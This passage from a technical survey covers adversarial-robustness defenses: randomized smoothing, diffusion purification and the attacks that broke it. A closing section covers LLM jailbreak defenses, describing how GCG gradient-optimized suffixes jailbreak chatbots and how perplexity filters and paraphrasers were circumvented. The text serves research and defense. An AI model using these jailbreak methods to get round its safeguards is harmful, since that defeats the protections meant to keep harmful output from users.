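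Suppose f gives the leading label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. Then no change with an ℓ₂ size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal-distribution function Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. R is the certified radius. In practice Cohen's team replaced p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

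Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its guess.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many receive that label.
3. It calculates a lower bound p on the true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If p is above one half, it returns the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

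Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "panda". The lower bound p is then about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57.

The proof considers what happens to the vote when an attacker moves the picture by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount, but because the noise is so large, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen's team worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes from this move, among all those that give "panda" at least a share p of the original copies. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even for that classifier the share after the move is

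Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves "panda" with at least Φ(2.29 − 2), or about 61% of the votes. This minimum falls to 50% at a distance of 0.57. Cohen's team also proved that guaranteeing a larger radius requires knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same vote shares would switch its answer.

The argument holds however the attacker chose δ. It covers every change smaller than R, even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the voting procedure, and has perfect gradients and unlimited computing time. The defender only has to draw the noise after the attacker submits the picture. The noise is then a small, replaceable secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

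Smoothing guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. If the classifier mislabels a clean picture of a panda as "bear", smoothing may certify "bear". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen's team reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean pictures.

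An attacker may also be able to keep the system from answering. Just inside the certified radius, the leading label may have barely more than half the votes, and a system that samples a limited number of copies will then often abstain.

### Putting a denoiser inside the proof

Smoothing works only if the base classifier can recognize very noisy pictures, and ordinary classifiers cannot. Cohen's team trained their classifier on noisy pictures. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead left an ordinary classifier f unchanged and put a denoiser D in front of it, so the system classifies each noisy copy as f(D(x + η)).

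This has the same form as the defenses that failed in 2018, but Salman's denoiser removes the Gaussian noise that the defender has just added, which the attacker can't control. The earlier denoisers tried to remove the attacker's change, which the attacker could redesign to survive the cleaning. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier treated as one. If the denoiser works badly, the classifier gives fewer of the noisy copies the same label, and the system certifies a smaller radius or abstains.

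Salman's team trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean picture and others to preserve the classifier's label for it. With an ordinary ResNet-50 and no denoiser, they could certify only 4% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% when they could not see inside the classifier. They also certified predictions from commercial image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon and others, which they could use only by sending pictures and reading the answers.

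*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from pictures at many noise levels. The model takes noisy pictures in the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, so the defender chooses the level at which (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies each noisy copy by √α. The model then estimates the clean picture in a single step.

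Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, adding a little new noise at each. That makes sharper pictures, but Carlini's team found that it also produced false details that caused classification errors. A blurry one-step estimate was easier to classify correctly. A newer multi-step method that adds no new noise did better still, though it ran the model 35 times for each copy.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the same system's accuracy on clean pictures in parentheses.

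| ℓ₂ radius | Classifier trained on noise, 2019 | Ordinary classifier with custom denoiser, 2020 | Ordinary classifier with diffusion model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 33% (60%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 14% (38%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | – | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | – | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The 2022 system also had a much stronger classifier, so the diffusion model accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Carlini's team certified 55.7% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier trained only on that dataset, compared with 41% for Salman's method. A stronger classifier with extra training data raised the 2022 result to 63.0%.

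A defender who cleans each picture once with the same diffusion model and classifies the result has no such guarantee. The theorem applies to the majority vote over many noisy copies, and a single copy may fall in the minority. A vote without a calculated radius also gives no guarantee, because nobody knows how large a change it can withstand. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) defeated uncertified diffusion defenses, even those that used a majority vote. These attacks do not contradict the theorem, which covers only changes within the certified radius.

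### What the guarantee costs

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took Cohen's team 110 seconds on one graphics processor. A defender who needs a prediction but no radius can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures. To speed up certification, *RRISE* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a fast estimator, which helps most when a defender certifies many inputs with the same classifier and noise.

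The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the system can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. In the 2022 ImageNet tests, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 60.0%, while the undefended classifier scored 88.6%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level from input to input.

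These radii are small next to the budgets in most attack studies. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change to every value gives 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table. A radius of 0.5 covers an attack that changes every value in the ImageNet picture by about a third of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale. Gao and colleagues could therefore fool a smoothed CIFAR-10 network without disproving the guarantee.

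Kassis and colleagues object that certified radii leave out many changes that people cannot see, and that thousands of runs per input are impractical. Both points are fair, but they make the guarantee less useful without making it false.

Other methods can prove robustness at the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but they lose more accuracy on clean pictures. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network that labels only 44.73% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so no future attack within this budget can lower it by more than another 0.4 points.

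All of these proofs also depend on a distance between inputs. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixel values by a large amount, so a small ℓ₂ radius does not cover the rotation. Text has no natural ℓ₂ distance, so certified filters for language models need another way to limit the attacker, such as a cap on the number of words added to a prompt.

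## 2021 to 2026: purification with diffusion models

Certification with a diffusion model requires thousands of noisy copies of each picture. A faster defense adds noise once, removes it with the model, and classifies the result. It offers no guarantee, but at first it seemed to withstand changes far larger than any certificate covers.

Yoon and colleagues proposed an early version of diffusion purification in 2021, using a close relative of a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Later researchers attacked DiffPure at the same budget and measured less than 50%, and as little as 17% when they counted an image as a failure if any one of many random runs failed.

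### How DiffPure cleans a picture

A diffusion model describes a gradual change from a clean picture, at time 0, to pure noise, at time 1. Its network learns from clean pictures how to reverse that change. DiffPure uses a model that someone has already trained and takes three steps:

1. It adds noise to the incoming picture x, up to a chosen time t\*:

   x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε.

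Here ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as time increases.
2. It runs the model backward from t\* to 0 in many small steps. In each step, the network estimates which change would make the noisy picture look more natural, and the program moves the picture slightly in that direction and adds a little new noise.
3. It gives the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

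For CIFAR-10, t\* is 0.1 and each step covers 0.001, so the picture passes through the network 100 times. With a standard noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.90, so the program multiplies each pixel value by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

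### Why noise was supposed to remove the attack

The hope was that the noise would drown out the attacker's pattern, and that the model would then produce a natural picture whatever the attacker had done. In support of this, Nie and colleagues proved that adding more of the same kind of noise to both clean and attacked pictures never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how much the two differ.

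The theorem is correct, but it applies to any two sets of pictures, so noise also brings pictures of cats closer to pictures of dogs. The theorem does not show how much of an attack is left at t\* = 0.1, or whether the attack disappears before the features the classifier needs.

A second theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean original x. If δ is the attacker's change, then with high probability

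‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + A(t\*),

where A(t\*) is positive and grows with the amount of noise. Nie's team used this to argue that t\* should not be too large. But the limit is always larger than the attacker's own change, so it cannot show that purification removes any of that change.

### The original test

Nie's team tested DiffPure much more seriously than most earlier designers had tested their defenses. Computing an exact gradient through 100 denoising steps normally requires storing every step's intermediate results, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Earlier purification studies had therefore used black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Nie's team used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It computes the gradient by solving a second equation that retraces the purification in reverse.

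They combined these gradients with AutoAttack and averaged over 20 random draws at each step (EOT). DiffPure had 89.02% accuracy on the whole test set without an attack, and 70.64% under attack on a random sample of 512 images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design and without extra training data had 65.24% under attack. In a separate test, DiffPure had 70.9% accuracy under an ℓ₂ attack and 55.0% under an attack that slightly bends the image, compared with 19.2% and 4.8% for a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

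One of their results conflicts with the idea that noise removes the attack. Taking the randomness out of the denoising steps made the defense more predictable and much easier to attack. With the same diffusion model and the same t\*, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%, although accuracy without an attack rose slightly, to 90.79%.

### 2023: better gradients

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but a computer solves its equation in finite steps, and small errors can lead the retraced path away from the one the picture took. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the method with a "surrogate process" that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through this shorter purification, which fits in memory, and then tests the finished picture on the full version.

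Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure had 74.38% robust accuracy when the attacker computed gradients with the adjoint method, but only 46.84% when the attacker used the surrogate process. The surrogate gradients came from a slightly different defense, yet they made the attack far more effective than the adjoint method, which was supposed to be exact.

The adjoint method had also overstated the robustness of SODEF, a defense that does not use a diffusion model. The underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76%, but when Lee and Kim computed the gradients directly, accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

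AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, about 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. BPDA, which many designers of purification defenses still considered the strongest attack, left it with 81.45%. BPDA usually substitutes the identity function for the defense when computing gradients. This worked well against rounding and JPEG compression in 2018, but the identity function is a poor approximation of a long denoising process. Designers who reused BPDA in its 2018 form were again testing a new defense with an attack built for older ones. BPDA had also left Yoon's 2021 defense with 66.91% accuracy, which direct gradients reduced to 33.48%.

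Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found a way to compute exact gradients without running out of memory. It relies on the fact that the backward pass needs the details of only one denoising step at a time:

1. Run the whole purification and keep only the picture produced by each step.
2. Run the last step again from its saved picture, this time storing the details needed for a gradient.
3. Compute the gradient for that step and delete the details.
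4. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original input.

This takes roughly one extra run of the purification. Memory use hardly grows with the number of steps, and Kang's team ran it on a 1,000-step process.

They also gave the attack a second goal. At each noise level, DiffAttack compares the picture while noise is being added, xₜ, with the partly cleaned picture at the same level, x′ₜ, and tries to push the two apart. The attack raises

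L_class + λ · Eₜ[ w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ],

where L_class is the usual classification loss, d is a distance, w(t) weights the noise levels, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The second term supplies a signal partway through the purification, so that less depends on a gradient that has to survive all the steps.

DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. Lee and Kim got almost the same result without a second goal. Kassis and colleagues later compared attacks with and without the second goal, using the same gradient code. On CIFAR-10, the two versions did equally well against DiffPure with majority voting. On ImageNet, the version with the second goal was weaker, leaving one classifier with 42.21% accuracy instead of 32.81%. Most of DiffAttack's improvement therefore seems to come from better gradients.

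### 2024: counting repeated attempts

DiffPure draws new noise every time it runs, so the classifier may label the same picture correctly once and wrongly the next time. The tests above judged each finished picture by a single draw. In 2024, *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, used ten draws per picture and reported both the average accuracy over the draws and a "worst of ten" accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if the classifier is right on all ten.

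DiffHammer also changes how the attack averages its gradients. EOT works best when one change to the picture can fool the classifier under most draws. If one change works for half the draws and a very different change works for the other half, the average gradient may point toward neither. DiffHammer looks for the largest group of draws under which a single change could fool the classifier, and gives that group's gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified pictures and sends the result back through only one representative run of the purification.

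The table gives their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Average over ten draws | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The first row shows that even without an attacker, almost a quarter of the pictures received a wrong label at least once in ten draws. Part of the fall from 91% to 23% therefore comes from the stricter way of counting, so the fall overstates the effect of the attack.

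### How quickly repeated attempts add up

Wang's team were measuring the "Nag Factor" that Lucas's team had described in 2023. If a defense mislabels a picture on 5% of independent draws, the chance of at least one mistake is 40% in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 99.4% in a hundred. A defense with a reported accuracy of 95% on single draws may therefore almost always fail against an attacker who keeps retrying.

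This calculation applies to one picture with a known error rate. Test results usually give an average over many pictures, which doesn't show how the errors are spread among them. The next table shows the share of pictures that fail at least once under three different spreads of errors, each with the same 5% average.

| How the errors are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
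| Every picture fails 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Half the pictures fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One picture in 20 always fails, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

DiffPure is somewhere between these extremes. Wang and colleagues measured an average error of about 9% on unaltered pictures. If every picture had that error rate, only 39% would be classified correctly in all ten draws, but 76.56% were. The errors are concentrated in difficult pictures, so a tester cannot work out the risk of repeated attempts from the average accuracy alone and has to run each picture many times.

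Wang's team proved that if an attacker can submit a picture M times, a tester needs at least M draws per picture to estimate the risk without bias. With fewer draws, the standard estimate tends to make the defense look safer than it is.

An attacker may need only one success, and how many attempts they get depends on the application. A login system may lock an account after a few failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry as often as they like.

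### 2025: errors in the gradient code

Exact gradients are difficult to program correctly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used them in an AutoAttack test, yet DiffPure kept 62.11% accuracy, much more than it kept against Lee and Kim's approximation. Kassis's team looked for the reason and found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. Their DiffBreak toolkit corrects these faults.

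One fault came from rounding. The program that runs the purification and the one that repeats each step to compute the gradient stored time in different number formats. The tiny differences added up over 100 steps, so the network received slightly different times on the two passes. In a test on one picture with DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was about as large as the gradient.

Another fault affected tests of purifiers that use the incoming picture as a guide. GDMP steers each denoising step so that the result stays close to the incoming picture. An attacker can therefore influence the result through both the noisy picture and the guide, but earlier attacks used only the noisy picture. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise, so the guide is the only route. Computing the gradient through the guide requires differentiating something that is already a derivative, which the usual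 software does not do by default. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing gradient restored, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 draws, and 2.73% when one wrong draw was enough for the attack to succeed.

MimicDiffusion looked robust because of obfuscated gradients, and much of the problem lay in the test software. A defender who read only the results could not have distinguished this from real robustness.

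The next table shows DiffPure's results in the successive tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two classifiers are a smaller and a larger WideResNet.

| Test | Gradient through the purifier | How the draws are counted | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One draw | Smaller | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One draw | Smaller | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Step by step, with a second goal | One draw | Smaller | 46.88% |
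| Liu and colleagues | Exact, with faults | One draw | Smaller | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | One draw | Smaller | 48.05% |
| Wang and colleagues | Selected draws | Worst of ten | Larger | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | Worst of ten | Larger | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | Majority of ten | Larger | 39.45% |

Correcting the gradients lowered single-draw accuracy under attack from 62.11% to 48.05%, but this only returned it to about the level Lee and Kim had reached two years earlier. The corrected attack used just ten steps, so it may understate what exact gradients can do. In a direct comparison under majority voting, accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate process and 39.45% with exact gradients, a difference of 11 pictures out of 256.

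The attacker also had more chances than the name "worst of ten" suggests. Both teams tested ten new draws of noise after every step of the attack and counted a success as soon as one draw led to a wrong label. Kassis's team allowed 100 steps, so the attacker got up to 1,000 draws on slightly different pictures. An attacker with a copy of the defense can run this search offline, but the real system draws new noise when it receives the chosen picture and may label it correctly.

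So 17.19% is not the share of pictures that would survive ten submissions of one finished adversarial example. Kassis's team also ran a test closer to that situation, which checked 20 draws of only the final picture. The same classifier kept 35.16% accuracy, although this attack ran for only 20 steps. Both figures are far below the defense's starting accuracy of about 90%.

Kassis's team argue that accurate gradients make DiffHammer's selection of draws unnecessary. Adding it reduced the number of correctly classified pictures by only three out of 256 under majority voting, but by 18 under worst of ten, where accuracy fell from 17.19% to 10.16%. They attribute this drop to random variation, but it is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size. Selecting draws may still help an attacker who needs only one success.

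### Majority voting

A defender can reduce the risk from repeated attempts by purifying each picture several times and taking the most common label. Suppose the classifier gives a particular wrong label after 40% of purifications and the right one after the rest. If each submission is purified once, an attacker who tries ten times has over a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. With a vote over 128 purifications, each submission has less than a 1% chance of succeeding.

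Voting works against the defender once an attacker makes the wrong label appear on more than half of the draws. If it appears on 60% of draws, the vote is wrong about 99% of the time. An attack on a voting system therefore has to change the label the classifier returns most often.

Under the corrected attack, voting gave DiffPure 39.45% accuracy with ten draws and 47.72% with 128, compared with 35.16% for one draw after each step. Purifying one copy on an NVIDIA A100 took 5.3 seconds, which is already too slow for many uses. Because a graphics processor can purify several copies at once, ten copies took only 6.5 seconds and 128 took 26.5.

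### What the DiffBreak theorem proves

Kassis's team also offer a theorem to explain why DiffPure fails. They describe the attack as changing the denoiser's parameters so that the denoiser produces adversarial images, and conclude that the theory behind this kind of purification no longer holds.

The usual argument for expectation over transformation (EOT) also applies to a system that includes a denoiser. The attacker wants to raise the average probability of a wrong label over all the random draws. Because the noise does not depend on the picture, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore estimate it by averaging the gradients from N draws, and the variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

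The attacker changes the denoiser's output by changing its input, while the denoiser's weights stay fixed. The proof gives no lower limit on how often the attack succeeds or on how much the output can change within a given budget.

Being able to compute a correct gradient through a purifier does not prove that the purifier fails, as randomized smoothing shows. A smoothed classifier with a diffusion denoiser meets the same conditions, and an attacker can average gradients through it in the same way, but no attack within its certified radius can change its majority answer.

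The theorem does counter a weaker argument for purification, which treats the denoiser as a fixed filter that attackers can only hope to get past. The denoiser is a neural network, so attackers can search for inputs that make it produce the wrong picture, just as they can with a classifier. Experiments have to measure how often the search succeeds, and the case against DiffPure depends on their results.

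### A low-frequency attack

With voting, DiffPure was still somewhat robust at 8/255. Kassis's team then dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change and attacked with broad, smooth changes. Their attack replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, using weights learned separately for each pixel. It also adds a direct change, which the averaging spreads over the surrounding area.

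Smooth changes to an image survive noise better than changes to isolated pixels. DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 41 units at a single pixel, but only about 6 when averaged over a 7-by-7 block of pixels. A shift of 8 units in one pixel is therefore lost in the noise, but a network that combines neighboring pixels can still detect the same shift across the whole block.

On CIFAR-10, with a vote over 128 draws, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight draws, accuracy fell to 0% for all three classifiers tested. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.78%.

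This attack uses a different threat model, which limits changes to a score of 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. Individual pixels may change by much more than 8 units. The result therefore does not contradict any claim about robustness at 8/255, and the 3% and 39.45% are not directly comparable. The claim that the changes are invisible depends on the LPIPS threshold, which Kassis's team took from earlier work.

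The attack does count against Nie and colleagues' broader claim that DiffPure defends against unforeseen kinds of attack, because a smooth change is one of those kinds. The evidence they gave was DiffPure's results on bent pictures, which came from the adjoint gradients that later proved unreliable.

### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu and colleagues asked whether DiffPure removes attacks or only makes them hard to optimize. They gave the attacker the random numbers the defense would use. The defense still added the same amount of noise, so if the noise removed the attack, knowing those numbers in advance should have made little difference.

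Liu's team tested two versions of diffusion purification, one that adds noise both before and during denoising and one that adds it only before. The version that adds noise only before denoising lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. The other version kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew the noise in both stages. Most of the robustness in both versions had come from noise that the attacker could not predict.

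This fits Nie's own finding that DiffPure was much weaker when its denoising was less random. It also supports the suspicion that the attack by Lucas's team, which left DiffPure with 67% accuracy under fixed noise, was too weak.

Liu's experiment shows that the usual explanation for why DiffPure works is mostly wrong. It does not break DiffPure as a defender would run it, because Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender to keep fresh noise secret, unless the attacker can learn the random-number generator's seed. The explanation matters in practice because a defender who relies on unpredictable noise is vulnerable to an attacker who tries repeatedly.

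The randomness of single draws cannot fully explain DiffPure's robustness. A vote of 128 draws gives nearly the same answer each time, yet DiffPure with such a vote kept 47.72% accuracy under attack, while an ordinary classifier falls to about zero. Averaging over noisy copies may itself make the system more robust, as it does in randomized smoothing. Or the gradients may still be too noisy for the attack to find the best direction. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) concluded that earlier work had explained neither how diffusion models increase robustness nor how to measure the increase properly when the defense is random.

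Liu's team suggests training the diffusion model on attacked images, so that it learns to remove attackers' changes as well as ordinary noise. They report that this consistently improves robustness. However, the defender must now train the purifier against particular attacks, and avoiding that was part of purification's original appeal.

### What purification still offers

DiffPure is much stronger than earlier defenses such as PixelDefend and ME-Net, which kept 9% and 15% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffPure with voting keeps about 40% to 48% under a better attack, without any change to the classifier. The best adversarially trained network reaches 73.71% at the same perturbation budget and labels an image in one pass.

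Combining purification with adversarial training may not help. Nie's team reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Wang's team tested one with 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. With DiffPure in front of it, its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 51.75% averaged over ten draws, and about 35% when each input was scored by its worst draw. A second classifier also became less robust with DiffPure. Two other purifiers did slightly better than DiffPure, but no combination clearly improved on the classifier alone.

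The evidence on neural compression is less settled. This defense uses a trained network to reduce a picture to a short code and rebuild it, much as JPEG does with fixed rules. The 2025 paper *Keep It Real* tested several such compressors with white-box and adaptive attacks. The attacks broke compressors that produced blurry or artificial pictures, but those that produced realistic ones were much harder to attack. The paper attributes this to the realism of the pictures and not to hidden gradients. This explanation gives more reason for confidence than a failed attack alone. However, DiffPure's first test also used an adaptive attack with gradients through the whole defense, and it still overestimated robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

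## 2023 to 2025: filters and detectors for language models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic way to jailbreak chatbots. It adds a suffix to a harmful request and uses gradients to choose the suffix's tokens (words or pieces of words). The suffix usually looks like gibberish, much as an image attack looks like noise, and researchers soon adapted the old image defenses to text.

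### Perplexity filters

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several of these adaptations. The simplest is a perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text. For a prompt X with n tokens,

log perplexity(X) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. Ordinary sentences score low and gibberish scores high. PixelDefend applied a similar idea to images.

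Jain's team set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They also tried a windowed filter, which checks each run of ten tokens separately. Across five small models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one. The plain filter wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter 9%.

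The team then gave GCG a second goal, to keep perplexity low. This version almost always passed the plain filter, but the windowed filter blocked more of these prompts. The most effective suffix length jailbroke the model on 52% of requests, but only 32% of those prompts got past the windowed filter. This surprised the researchers, because an attacker on images can usually fool a classifier and a detector together. They pointed out that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack, and that better text optimizers might remove the defender's advantage.

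Other attacks soon got past perplexity filters. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the AutoDAN attacks do so by producing natural-looking text. *MemPoison* (2026) reports the same weakness in filters that protect an AI agent's stored memories. Perplexity measures fluency, not harm, and Jain's threshold let every plainly worded harmful request through by design.

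### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Paraphrasing is the text version of purification. A second language model rewrites the prompt, as Defense-GAN rebuilds an image, to try to remove the adversarial suffix while keeping the request. Retokenization is a milder change that keeps the text but randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Randomly resizing an image similarly presents the same content in a slightly different form.

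The table gives the share of harmful requests that two models answered in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

| Model | No suffix | GCG suffix, no defense | GCG suffix, paraphrased | GCG suffix, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect, but it also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%. Retokenization made Vicuna slightly worse at refusing harmful requests that had no suffix, probably because its safety training had used normally tokenized text.

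Jain's team attacked the paraphraser by searching for an input that it would turn into a working adversarial string. They found one that made Llama 2 reproduce all ten tokens of the target. Image transformations can be attacked in the same way. The team demonstrated the attack on a single string and expected it to be much harder without access to the paraphrasing model.

Their adaptive test of retokenization was weaker because they computed the attack without the random splitting and did not use EOT. The adaptive attack's failure to beat the original one is therefore little evidence of robustness. Li, Xu and colleagues later tested eight defenses for language models that grade other models' answers in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025). Retokenization reduced attack success the most, but it also substantially worsened the grading of honest answers.

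### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing. The system makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and runs the language model on every copy. A separate check, JB, gives each response a 1 if it is a jailbreak and a 0 if not. The system then takes a vote:

V = 1 if (1/N) · Σⱼ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > ½, and 0 otherwise,

where Qⱼ is the j-th altered copy. It returns one of the responses that agree with the majority.

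GCG suffixes proved fragile. Without a defense, they succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM with eight or more copies reduced both to below 1%. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewords the request in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Random typos also hurt normal use. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

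SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, but a much weaker one than randomized smoothing offers for images. It assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters have changed. If α is the chance that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak, the defense succeeds with probability

Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

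C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of a prompt that size alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If changing five suffix characters is enough to break the attack, α is about 0.99 and the vote almost always blocks it, but if it takes 15, α is close to zero and the vote almost always fails.

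The attacker influences k by choosing the suffix. Unlike the guarantee for images, SmoothLLM's guarantee therefore covers only attacks that are already fragile. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes replacing this all-or-nothing assumption with a probabilistic one.

Robey's team also tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. The defense has no usable gradient, so they computed attack prompts on a differentiable stand-in and then tried them on the real system. They worked no better than prompts computed on an undefended model. The defense may be strong, or the stand-in may be a poor copy of it. Athalye and colleagues had encountered the problem of poor stand-ins with image defenses in 2018.

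Fluent attacks are a clearer problem for defenses that change characters, because a language model, like a person, can usually read a sentence with a few typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that character changes protect only moderately against reworded requests, and proposes changes that preserve a prompt's meaning instead.

### Erase-and-check

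Kumar and colleagues developed a defense with a guarantee that does not depend on how the attack works. Erase-and-check uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To guard against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. It runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter again, then erases the last two, and so on up to d.
3. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

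Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request P. When the procedure erases 20 tokens, what remains is exactly P. If the filter flags P on its own, erase-and-check must reject the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix contains. In symbols, with α now standing for the suffix,

E[ erase-and-check(P + α) ] ≥ E[ filter(P) ]  for every α of at most d tokens,

where 1 means "harmful" and E is the average over harmful requests. To certify the defense, a tester only has to measure the filter on requests that nobody has attacked. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of AdvBench requests, so 92% is also the certified detection rate. A small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 of its test requests. With d = 20, the two versions correctly accepted 97% and 98% of safe prompts.

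The guarantee rests on the same principle as the certificates for image classifiers, but it caps the number of added tokens instead of the distance between images. It only has to cover attempts to make a harmful prompt look safe, because nobody needs to stop an attacker from making a safe prompt look harmful.

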